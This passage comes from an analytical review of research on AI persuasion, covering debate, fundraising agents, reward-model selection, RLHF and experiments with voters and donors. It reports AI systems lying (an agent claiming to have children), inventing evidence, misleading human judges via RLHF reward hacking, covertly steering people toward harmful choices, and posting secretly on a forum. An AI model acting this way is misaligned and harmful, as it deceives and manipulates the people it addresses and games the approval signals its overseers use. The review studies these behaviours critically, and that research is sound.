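| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The selected speeches clearly helped people find the right answer, and debate helped them more than consultancy did. People were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters.

These figures measure how often the judge picks the right answer, not how persuasive the model is. When a model debates a copy of itself, its overall win rate is 50 per cent however persuasive it is. The judge's accuracy depends on how much more persuasive the model is when it defends the right answer than when it defends the wrong one. On the Elo scale, 88 per cent accuracy corresponds to a lead of about 350 points for the side with the right answer. If practice added 200 points to both sides, the model would be much more persuasive, but the judge would still be right 88 per cent of the time.

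In consultancy, greater persuasiveness can even make the judge less accurate. As before, let $t$ and $f$ be the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts. If half the consultants defend the wrong answer, then

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{t+f}{2}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{t+(1-f)}{2}.$$

A consultant that convinced every judge would have a 100 per cent win rate, but the judges would be right only half the time. At an accuracy of 78 per cent, $t-f$ is 0.56 and the win rate could be anywhere from 28 to 72 per cent.

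Khan and colleagues used model judges to measure persuasiveness and judge accuracy. The judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debaters improved more when they defended the right answer. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. The experiments with people compared formats but didn't include a similar range of weaker and stronger speakers, so they don't show whether selection by a model made the speeches more persuasive to people, or whether people would have judged just as accurately with unselected speeches.

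The verified quotations also gave the right side an advantage that it wouldn't have in most conversations. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people were unsure of the answer, models persuaded them of true and false claims equally well. False claims were less persuasive than true ones only when people were already confident of the truth. But people gave only 21 per cent of their initial answers with at least 90 per cent confidence, and 45 per cent of those answers were wrong. Truth also had a smaller advantage when models did the persuading than when humans did. So even if a model learns to argue well for right answers when a program checks its quotations, people may still believe it when it argues for wrong ones.

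### Asking people for donations

In the fourth study, *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024), Hong, Lin and colleagues asked people to give up some of their own money. They began with 1,017 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate up to $2 to Save the Children. Their method assumes that it is easier to see what a persuader should have said after the other person has reacted.

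A language model read each finished conversation and suggested better lines at different points. A second model, fine-tuned on the human conversations, wrote how the conversation might have continued, and a third estimated the resulting donation. This produced a collection five times the size of the original. The researchers fine-tuned the second model because the first models they used to simulate people were too agreeable. They also trained another version of it on the quarter of conversations with the lowest donations, to imitate people who are hard to persuade.

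A model with 7 billion parameters then learned from the old and new conversations by offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed collection of conversations instead of new ones. It estimated $Q(s,a)$, the donation to expect if word $a$ came next in conversation $s$, and $V(s)$, the donation to expect from that point in general. The final model chose words with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\, e^{\alpha\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))},$$

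where $\pi_\beta$ is a model fine-tuned to imitate the conversations and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the expected donation counts. A word that promised a larger donation than usual therefore became more likely.

Fifteen people talked to the resulting agent and five alternatives, and could keep whatever they didn't donate. The researchers also ran 400 conversations per agent with GPT-3.5 playing four kinds of user, two of them unfriendly or sceptical.

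| Agent | How it learned | Average donation, people | Average donation, simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | Reinforcement learning on human and rewritten conversations | $0.57 | $0.85 |
| Zero-shot | Reinforcement learning on conversations written by GPT-3.5 | $0.52 | $0.64 |
| ProCoT | No training (GPT-3.5 with a list of strategies) | $0.51 | $0.40 |
| GDP-Zero | No training (GPT-3.5 searching over strategies) | $0.42 | $0.35 |
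| RFT | Imitation of the best human and rewritten conversations | $0.35 | $0.51 |
| SFT | Imitation of the best human conversations | $0.31 | $0.42 |

The hindsight agent raised the most money from both audiences, but the result with people is very uncertain. According to the paper, each person talked to every agent three times but had only nine conversations in total, which is impossible with six agents. The more generous reading gives 45 conversations per agent. Even then, the 5-cent lead over the next best agent would have a standard error of about 15 cents. The 26-cent lead over the weakest agent would be about twice its standard error, before accounting for repeated conversations with the same people.

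Both prompted agents raised more than the imitation-trained agents when talking to people, but less when talking to simulated users. This reversal may be due to chance or to the larger share of sceptics among the simulated users, since the prompted agents tended to give up after a refusal. Testing only with simulated users would have made a developer much more confident in the benefits of training.

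Little of this training counts as self-generated dialogue, because other models rewrote or invented the conversations and the hindsight agent also learned from human ones. Still, the zero-shot agent trained only on conversations that a model had made up, and it did about as well with people as the best prompted agent.

Hong and colleagues say that the hindsight agent adapts its approach to the person. In one example, the user says that she has children to worry about. The agent replies that it has children too and that it hurts to see them suffer, then describes other children dying of cholera. Hong and colleagues present this as a well-chosen emotional appeal. The agent's claim to have children is also a lie, and most of the definitions discussed earlier would count it as manipulation. The agent may have picked it up from the human fundraisers, for whom it could have been true. A measure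 based only on donations would reward the claim whether or not it was true.

### Human tests since 2024

Later studies, such as Han and colleagues' work on ToMAP and *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, have mostly kept testing persuaders on models. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) tries to make the simulated players more like people. More realistic players could make practice more useful, but they would not by themselves show that the skills carry over to people.

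El and Zou's small test of sales pitches is probably the best evidence that something learned from simulated listeners also appeals to people. Its human participants preferred the trained model's pitches about as often as the simulated customers did. But choosing between product descriptions is different from being talked out of an opinion. Dalmiere and colleagues' experiment did measure people's attitudes, but its models hadn't practised on other models.

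No large randomised experiment appears to have tested whether self-play, or practice on simulated listeners, makes a model better at changing people's attitudes. Such an experiment would randomly assign people to talk to either the version of the model from before this training or the version from after it. If individual changes in opinion varied as much as in the earlier invented example, about 1,100 people per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a three-point gain. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political persuasion were much larger.

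## What does training on human reactions add?

A developer who doubts that a simulated parent reacts like a real one can have the model write the arguments and use real people's reactions to choose which ones to keep. The model still generates the text, but the information about what works comes from people. In the bound by Li and colleagues, human reactions are the outside signal that lets the model, or the system around it, end up with more information than it had at the start.

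### Choosing replies by their effect on people

In the largest study of this kind, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models. The persuasive conversations covered 707 political issues and lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. The control group talked to a model about something harmless, such as dogs or working from home.

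The researchers used people's reactions in two ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning. They took conversations from their first experiment and removed those with the six least persuasive models. They then predicted each person's final opinion from their first opinion, age, politics and other details, and kept the quarter of conversations in which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction. They trained two open models, the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, to imitate these conversations.

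Little of that training text was self-generated. Judging by the group sizes in the study's supplement, GPT-4o wrote the model's side of about three quarters of the eligible conversations, and the larger Llama about a tenth. The smaller Llama was one of the six excluded models, so it learned only from other models' successful conversations.

To build the reward model, the researchers cut each conversation off after every turn and trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict from each partial conversation how persuasive the whole one would be. In later conversations, the reward model chose each reply from 12 candidates, or from 20 in the last experiment.

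The table shows how far each version moved people on the 100-point scale, compared with the control group. The closed models have no fine-tuning figures because the researchers couldn't fine-tune them in the same way.

| Model | No persuasion training | Fine-tuned | Reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.93 | 6.72 | 8.97 | 9.07 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.64 | 7.81 | 9.76 | 9.93 |
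| GPT-3.5 | 8.38 | – | 8.09 | – |
| GPT-4o (August 2024), second experiment | 8.55 | – | 8.40 | – |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 11.44 | – | 11.50 | – |
| GPT-4o (August 2024), third experiment | 8.62 | – | 8.89 | – |
| Grok-3 | 9.05 | – | 9.66 | – |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 10.51 | – | 11.78 | – |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.76 | – | 12.74 | – |

According to the paper's abstract, post-training raised persuasiveness by "as much as 51%". This matches the first row, where the reward model raised the effect from 5.93 to 8.97 points. That is the largest relative gain from the reward model in the table, and it occurred in the model with the lowest starting effect. The larger Llama gained 28 per cent. The closed models gained an average of 0.63 points on a baseline of 9.8, or about 6 per cent.

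Fine-tuning had a much smaller effect. The 95 per cent interval for its average effect on the two Llama models runs from −0.17 to 0.69 points, which rules out an average gain of one point or more.

With the reward model, the small Llama became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with limited computing resources could therefore build highly persuasive systems. This worry is reasonable, but a fine-tuned copy of GPT-4o scored all 12 of the Llama's candidate replies at every turn, so the scorer accounted for most of the system's computing power.

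### Why this isn't a model teaching itself

A simple calculation separates what the model contributed from what people contributed. Suppose the candidate replies at one turn would have normally distributed effects on a person, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with those effects. Showing the person the highest-scoring of $N$ candidates then improves the reply by an average of

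$$\Delta = m_N\,\rho\,\sigma,$$

where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for 20.

Here $\sigma$ comes from differences in how well the model's replies work, and $\rho$ comes from the human data. If $\rho$ is zero, the system chooses at random and the gain is zero, however many candidates the model writes. The formula also fits the weaker results for the closed models. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that these models' candidates were too alike for the choice to matter much, which would mean a small $\sigma$. Drawing 20 candidates instead of 12 would have increased the gain by only about 15 per cent.

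So the result shows that the Llama models could already write replies more persuasive than their usual ones, often enough that a dozen attempts would include some. It doesn't show that they could have picked out those replies without data from people. A direct test would be to train a second reward model on simulated listeners' reactions to the same messages and measure how much of the 2.32-point average gain remained. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't do this. Much of the gain might disappear, since the models tested by Chen and colleagues were little better than chance at recognising which replies had changed someone's mind.

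They also didn't use the reward model to train the writer by reinforcement learning, though a developer probably would. Doing so might have produced a larger gain, or it might have taught the writer to exploit errors in the reward model's predictions.

### What the persuasive replies had in common

The most persuasive conversations were full of facts, or at least checkable claims. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned models one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values, and counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more claims were more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per additional claim. Providing information worked best, while moral appeals and listening at length before arguing did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

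Across the eight strategies, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77. With so few strategies, this estimate is imprecise, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. The researchers also randomised the strategy, not the number of claims. A model told to lead with evidence may also organise its case better or sound more confident, and either could persuade people.

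Information density explains less of the reward model's success. With the reward model, the Llama models made 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would add about 0.35 points, or 15 per cent of the 2.32-point gain. The rest may have come from better claims, or from something the researchers didn't measure, such as tone or timing.

### What happened to accuracy

A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored 466,769 claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). 81 per cent of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, the scores correlated at 0.84 with the average ratings of two professional fact-checkers.

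The loss of accuracy mentioned earlier varied a lot with the kind of training. The changes below are all in percentage points.

| Comparison | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama models, with and without the reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Llama models, with and without fine-tuning | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Closed models in the third experiment, with and without the reward model | +0.80 | −0.30 (not significant) |
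| GPT-4o of March 2025 and of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

With the Llama models, the reward model caused a small but clear loss of accuracy. With the closed models, it made replies slightly more persuasive without a detectable loss of accuracy. Fine-tuning made the claims more accurate and hardly changed how persuasive they were, possibly because the Llama models were imitating conversations written mainly by GPT-4o.

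By far the largest drop came from OpenAI's update to GPT-4o. The two versions are thought to be the same size, so the difference probably comes from post-training, but outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed. The update may not have been meant to affect persuasion. Still, it shows that a developer can change a model's persuasiveness more through ordinary post-training than these researchers did on purpose.

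Prompting also reduced accuracy substantially. When told to rely on information, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share of claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent.

The researchers also estimated how persuasive a model could be if someone combined all these methods. They used the rest of their data to predict which combinations of model, prompt, personal information and training would be most persuasive, then looked at 500 conversations that had used them. Those conversations moved people by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. They contained 22.5 claims each, of which 30 per cent (about seven) were inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16 per cent (about one) were inaccurate.

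The inaccurate claims were not necessarily what persuaded people. In one condition, the researchers told the larger Llama to make up evidence whenever this would help. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but the persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower than with honest instructions, a difference that could be due to chance. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive. This suggests that inaccuracy is a by-product of making more claims. But a 2.5-point increase is a weak test of whether lying persuades, because most of what the model said was no less accurate than before.

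### Is this manipulation?

The answer depends on the definition, and partly on which feature of the conversations one has in mind.

Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, false claims about a policy can be manipulative even without intent. People heard slightly more of these claims from the Llama models when the reward model was used. But nobody has shown that the claims caused the extra persuasion, so the gain could still have come from honest arguments.

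Noggle's account is harder to apply when a model gets a statistic wrong, because it depends on what the speaker believes. It clearly covers the condition in which the model was told to invent evidence. It also seems to cover the storytelling strategy, in which models were told to begin with a story about someone they had recently spoken to online, though they had no such person to describe. Checking claims about public policy would probably miss most of these invented stories, so the accuracy figures may understate how much deception the conversations contained.

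Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if it is hidden and exploits a weakness. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed every model not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. Participants knew from the consent form that they might talk to an AI, and someone who rates the same policy before and after a one-sided conversation may well guess that it was meant to persuade them. Participants were much less likely to guess that another model was choosing each reply for its predicted effect on them.

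There is also some evidence of a weakness. People who talked to the Llama models with the reward model rated how much they had learned 3.3 points higher on a 100-point scale, although a smaller share of the claims was accurate. More than 25 claims in an average-length conversation is nearly three a minute, far fewer than the forty imagined earlier but still more than most people could check.

Klenk's account fits best. The reward model ranked replies by how much they would persuade the person, so a good reason counted only if it persuaded her. A system like this is manipulative in Klenk's sense because it is indifferent to whether its arguments are good, even if it doesn't prefer bad ones. The researchers built it that way for a legitimate purpose, to find out how persuasive such systems can be.

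### Training on arguments that people have rated

Fine-tuning looks more effective in the experiment by Dalmiere and colleagues, who trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters in stages. Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments moved readers 0.30 standard deviations further than the previous stage, which was training on conspiracy websites. In every condition except the neutral text, the model adapted its text to the reader's background, politics and values. Participants had to read each text for at least 45 seconds and couldn't reply.

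The difference from Hackenburg and colleagues' result may come from the earlier conspiracy training. Training on ordinary arguments probably improves a model a lot when it has just learned to write like a conspiracy website. The Llama models in the larger study had already been through general training in conversation, so 9,000 good examples may have taught them little. Dalmiere and colleagues had no group that read texts from the original Llama model, or from one trained only on the persuasive arguments. We therefore can't tell from their result whether fine-tuning on those arguments made the model more persuasive than the original or partly undid the effect of the conspiracy training.

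The study also provides little evidence about self-generated text, because none of the persuasive arguments came from the Llama model that learned from them. The arguments came from the Anthropic experiment described earlier, in which both people and Claude models had written them. Dalmiere and colleagues didn't sort the arguments by author, so they can't say how much the model learned from each group.

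In the last stage, the researchers used IPO, a preference optimisation method, to train the model on pairs of arguments for the same claim whose readers had changed their ratings by very different amounts. The extra gain was 0.03 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly −0.18 to 0.24. The pairs may have been a poor guide to which argument was better, because the rating change for each argument seems to come from a single reader. The difference within a pair might only show that one reader was easier to persuade than the other.

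GPT-4's texts did no better than the neutral text, which is surprising because a single message of about 200 words from GPT-4o moved readers by 6 points in Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment. GPT-4 is an older model, and people who read ten texts in a row may pay less attention to each, though the small Llama's texts did move readers under the same conditions.

The effect of training also depended on readers' initial opinions. Persuasive fine-tuning had an advantage of 0.146 on the study's scale among people who initially agreed least with the statements, but only 0.019 among those who agreed most and had less room to increase their agreement. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, and some of its other estimates are hard to believe. For example, it puts GPT-4 well ahead of the neutral text for a reader with a typical starting opinion, although the two groups'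 opinions changed by almost exactly the same amount.

### When people reward answers that look right

Most developers train models to write replies that people approve of, rather than to change political opinions. Training for approval could still teach a model to be convincing when it is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Their model learned from the scores its answers received, unlike the models whose replies Hackenburg and colleagues selected.

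In one task, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters chose one of two answers to a QuALITY reading question and argued for it. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such questions and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. In a programming task, a model of similar size wrote code. The researchers had too little human feedback to train a reward model for that task, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because they had found that people usually checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

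Forty-five people then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes per reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes per program. The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training, but people approved of them more often.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate before | Judges' error rate after |
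|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

If accuracy had stayed exactly the same, these figures would show which answers gained approval. Let $w$ and $r$ be the increases in wrong and right answers approved, per 100 answers. Approval rises by $w + r$ and errors rise by $w - r$. In the programming task, $w + r = 14.3$ and $w - r = 14.4$, so almost all of the extra approval went to wrong programs. In the first reading experiment, $w = 10.8$ and $r = -4.8$, so people approved more wrong answers and fewer right ones.

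The judges' comments suggest how this happened. After training, the reading model defended wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence and with consistent but untrue arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the tests people were likely to try. Under most of the accounts discussed earlier, inventing evidence for a wrong answer would be manipulation if the model had learned to do it because it worked.

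These results are now in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may account for much of the findings. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one experiment and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claim.

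Chandna and colleagues dispute whether Wen and colleagues showed models learning to mislead people under ordinary training. They don't deny that rewarding human approval gives a model an incentive to do so. Carroll also worked on the experiments in which models learned to encourage susceptible simulated users, so he has no reason to think the problem is imaginary. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings, so the other two results might still hold. But the original percentages aren't a reliable guide to what approval training does until someone corrects and repeats those two experiments as well.

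## How far do AI systems change people's beliefs and choices?

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers tell a finished system to change people's minds and measure the result. These experiments show how persuasive models already are, which is the baseline that practice on self-generated dialogue would have to improve on. They don't show where the skill came from, which could be pretraining, ordinary post-training, the prompt or the format of the conversation.

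### AI against champion debaters and canvassers

The hardest test so far is *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, such as raising the state pension age, from 0 to 100, then exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or one of six AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

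The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and received about eight hours' pay for research. The best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuader | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
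| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved opinions by about 12.9 points on average. The last lead in the table is larger than the difference from this average because it uses only the AI conversations from the same experiment, in which AI did slightly better. Even the coached debaters were only five points more persuasive than random online workers, so expertise made less difference than one might expect.

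The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have said instead. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more checkable claims, but they became only one point more persuasive, which could have been chance.

No individual human persuader beat the AI average either; the highest estimate was 9.9 points. The estimation method pulls each person's result towards the group average, so it could hide an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI average, but chance would produce about 16 if all the humans were as good as the AI.

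### Why the AI did better

The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. So the researchers also tested AI models with instructions to write about 51 words and a delay of about 92 seconds before each reply. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a 95 per cent interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

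The limits cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants also rated the AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, and these ratings fell almost twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment or feeling understood. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage came largely from supplying more information.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. The reported increase after coaching implies that debaters made about 4.6 claims per conversation, yet they did as well as the slowed-down AI, which made 12. The limits also changed both length and speed, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

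The interface may also have favoured the AI. People couldn't paste prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Since people speak much faster than they type, the AI's lead might be smaller in a spoken conversation, which the study did not test.

A model that learned in self-play to write longer, denser speeches might become more persuasive to people without getting better at choosing or constructing arguments. Such speeches wouldn't necessarily be less accurate. In the 2026 study, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less so.

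### Persuading voters

Changing someone's preferred candidate can be harder than changing their opinion of a policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates before elections in the US, Canada and Poland. More than 2,300 Americans took part before the 2024 presidential election. In a commentary on the research, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the effect on the American participants' support for a candidate at 2 to 3 points out of 100.

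Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table compares people who talked to a candidate's chatbot with people who talked to the rival's.

| Election | Candidate | Increase in stated votes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| US, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
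| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland, 2025 | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These figures combine the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates. The change from before to after a conversation with the chatbot supporting a given candidate was smaller: 2.1 points for Harris, 1.4 for Trump, 5.0 for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre. All the figures are based on what participants said about voting, and nobody checked how they actually voted.

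In Canada, telling the pro-Poilievre chatbot to avoid facts and evidence cut its before-and-after effect from 7.2 points to 2.5. The same instruction made no clear difference for the pro-Carney chatbot, so facts may have mattered less in some of these conversations than in the debates about British policy. The chatbots' claims were not always accurate, and Vargiu and Nai report that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims across countries and models.

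The US results may be smaller because most Americans already had firm opinions about Harris and Trump. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effects reached double digits on the 100-point scale. Most voters had probably not thought much about that question before.

Even the smaller US effects compare well with political advertising, which Vargiu and Nai say shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. But the participants had agreed to take part in a conversation, while people can ignore an advert.

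### Differences between models, formats and topics

Earlier research found no overall advantage for AI over human persuaders. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined 12 comparisons between the two from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.05 to 0.09. The researchers stopped searching for studies in May 2025, so the newest model they included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

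The individual results varied more than chance would explain. Model, format and topic had no significant effect when the researchers examined each separately. When they examined all three together, AI did better, compared with people, in conversations than in single messages (by 0.49 standard deviations), on health than on politics (0.22), and with GPT-4 models than with Claude 3 models (0.24).

The same analysis puts GPT-3 models ahead of GPT-4 models by 0.22, which is hard to believe. The researchers warn that they may have fitted too many factors to too few results. In their data, all the Claude comparisons used conversations, while all those for GPT-3 used single messages. Only GPT-4 models were tested in both formats, and the topics differed, with conversations about politics in one study and single messages about health in another. The data therefore provide little basis for separating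 the effect of the model from those of format and topic.

Experiments that directly compare conversations with static messages disagree on whether conversations are more persuasive. Hackenburg's 2025 study found that they were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive, depending on the model, according to *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026). But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

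If the AI's main advantage is how fast it can supply information, we would expect AI and people to perform about equally in many of the older studies. Seven of the 12 comparisons in the meta-analysis used a single message, which a person can prepare in advance. Better models and prompts probably also account for some of the later improvement.

### How long the effects last

Most of the change in opinion seems to disappear within months. According to Vargiu and Nai, about a third of the effect in the US election experiment remained a month later. If the original effect was 2 to 3 points, that leaves roughly one point or less.

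Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations in the first two experiments and five months after those in the third. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15 per cent of its original size. The human persuaders' effects had also declined substantially. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, and the people who answered it may have differed from those who didn't.

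Some beliefs may stay changed for longer. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, cites an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent, a reduction that persisted two months later. One possible explanation is that a person who learns why a conspiracy theory is wrong may have no reason to return to it, while someone who changes her mind about the pension age will keep hearing arguments from both sides. But the studies also used different topics, measures and follow-up periods, so there may be other explanations.

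A temporary effect can matter when a decision comes soon after the conversation. A campaign would gain little by persuading someone ten months before an election, but it might win her vote by talking to her the day before. A fundraiser keeps the money even if the donor later loses interest in the charity.

### Hypothetical choices and real money

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) comes closer to testing manipulation than the political experiments do. It randomly assigned 233 people to a neutral agent or one of two manipulative agents. Both manipulative agents covertly tried to steer participants towards harmful options in financial and emotional scenarios, and one also had a set of manipulative strategies to draw on.

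In the emotional scenarios, people's decisions shifted towards a harmful option in 42.3 per cent of cases with the ordinary manipulative agent, 41.5 per cent with the strategy-equipped one and 12.8 per cent with the neutral one. People moved towards the best option in 28.2 per cent of cases with the neutral agent, compared with 11.7 per cent with the ordinary manipulative agent. Across both kinds of scenario, the manipulative agents raised people's ratings of the options they secretly promoted by 0.34 to 0.68 standard deviations relative to the neutral agent.

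Adding explicit strategies made no visible difference in the emotional scenarios. Google DeepMind likewise found that instructions to manipulate had little effect on policy opinions. The ordinary agent may already have been using similar tactics, or its biased advice may have been enough. Either way, the experiment shows that an agent with a hidden aim can make people's stated decisions worse.

Those decisions had no real consequences for the participants, however. The results could exaggerate the danger, because someone who accepts bad advice about an imaginary investment might check it before risking her savings. They could also underestimate it, because people might be more vulnerable in a real emotional crisis than in a hypothetical one.

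In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and assigned them to talk to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers or to a non-political control chatbot. Participants then chose how much of the bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. The researchers told Claude to explain what donations achieve in practice, because they had previously found that the information-heavy conversations that change opinions best are less effective at getting people to act politically.

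In the latest version of the paper, people gave 21.3 pence more than the control group after talking to the AI and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser. The widely quoted claim that AI was nearly three times as effective comes from the first version, which gave these figures as 17.2 and 6.4 pence. That ratio is imprecise because the 95 per cent interval for the canvassers' effect ran from 0 to 12.8 pence. The difference between AI and canvassers in that version was clearer, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1 pence.

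Linch thinks the researchers overstate this result because donations of less than a pound may not tell us much about larger ones. The canvassing firm's own records show that its usual work had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each. The canvassers may be better than the AI at winning gifts of that size.

The AI's advantage in donations had also disappeared by the follow-up, about four and a half months later. When the researchers gave people another £1, they could no longer detect any effect of the earlier conversation on their generosity.

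### Reaching people outside an experiment

Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Experimenters pay participants to read and reply, but a campaign has to compete with everything else on a person's phone. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That would cut the cost per persuaded voter by a quarter to a half, a useful saving but much smaller than the low price of generating text might suggest.

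The experiments also leave out many influences that compete with a chatbot in ordinary life. Vargiu and Nai point out that voters hear many opposing messages and can avoid sources they dislike. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that an AI that is more persuasive than human strangers might not be more persuasive than someone the listener already knows and trusts. So far, labelling messages as written by AI has not made them less persuasive, though people might in principle learn to discount anything they recognise as AI-generated.

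Linch accepts that AI beats professionals in experiments but puts its general persuasive ability somewhere between that of a median person and a median professional. This is partly because AI persuasion seems to have had little influence in the world. Linch also defines persuasion much more broadly, including building relationships and influencing whole communities, so the estimate doesn't contradict the experimental results.

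Before the Wisconsin Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used an AI assistant to text undecided voters. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that, according to the group, more than 1.1 million people received messages and over 10,000 replied. Taylor won easily, but nobody has published a measurement of how much the assistant contributed.

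A rough calculation suggests that it contributed little. If everyone who replied had been swayed as much as participants in the US election experiment, about 3 percentage points, that would have produced 300 extra votes. Even the largest effect in the Canadian experiment, 9.8 points, would have produced fewer than 1,000. The calculation leaves out any effect of the first text on people who didn't reply, but it also assumes that everyone who replied had a full conversation.

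These numbers also help explain why field evidence is missing. A total effect of 300 votes would be about 0.03 percentage points across everyone who received a text, far too small for an ordinary experiment to detect. A campaign could learn more by randomly assigning only the people who reply to either a persuasive assistant or a neutral one. With 5,000 people in each group, and a survey that reached them all, it would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3-percentage-point difference in how they voted.

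The closest thing to a field experiment with a measured effect took place on the forum ChangeMyView, where researchers in Zurich secretly used anonymous accounts to post replies written by GPT-4o. According to Linch, the accounts changed people's minds more often than about 98 per cent of real users. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o had written in the style of the forum, the model reached only about the 78th percentile. The two results use different measures, so they don't prove that laboratory tests underestimate how persuasive AI is.

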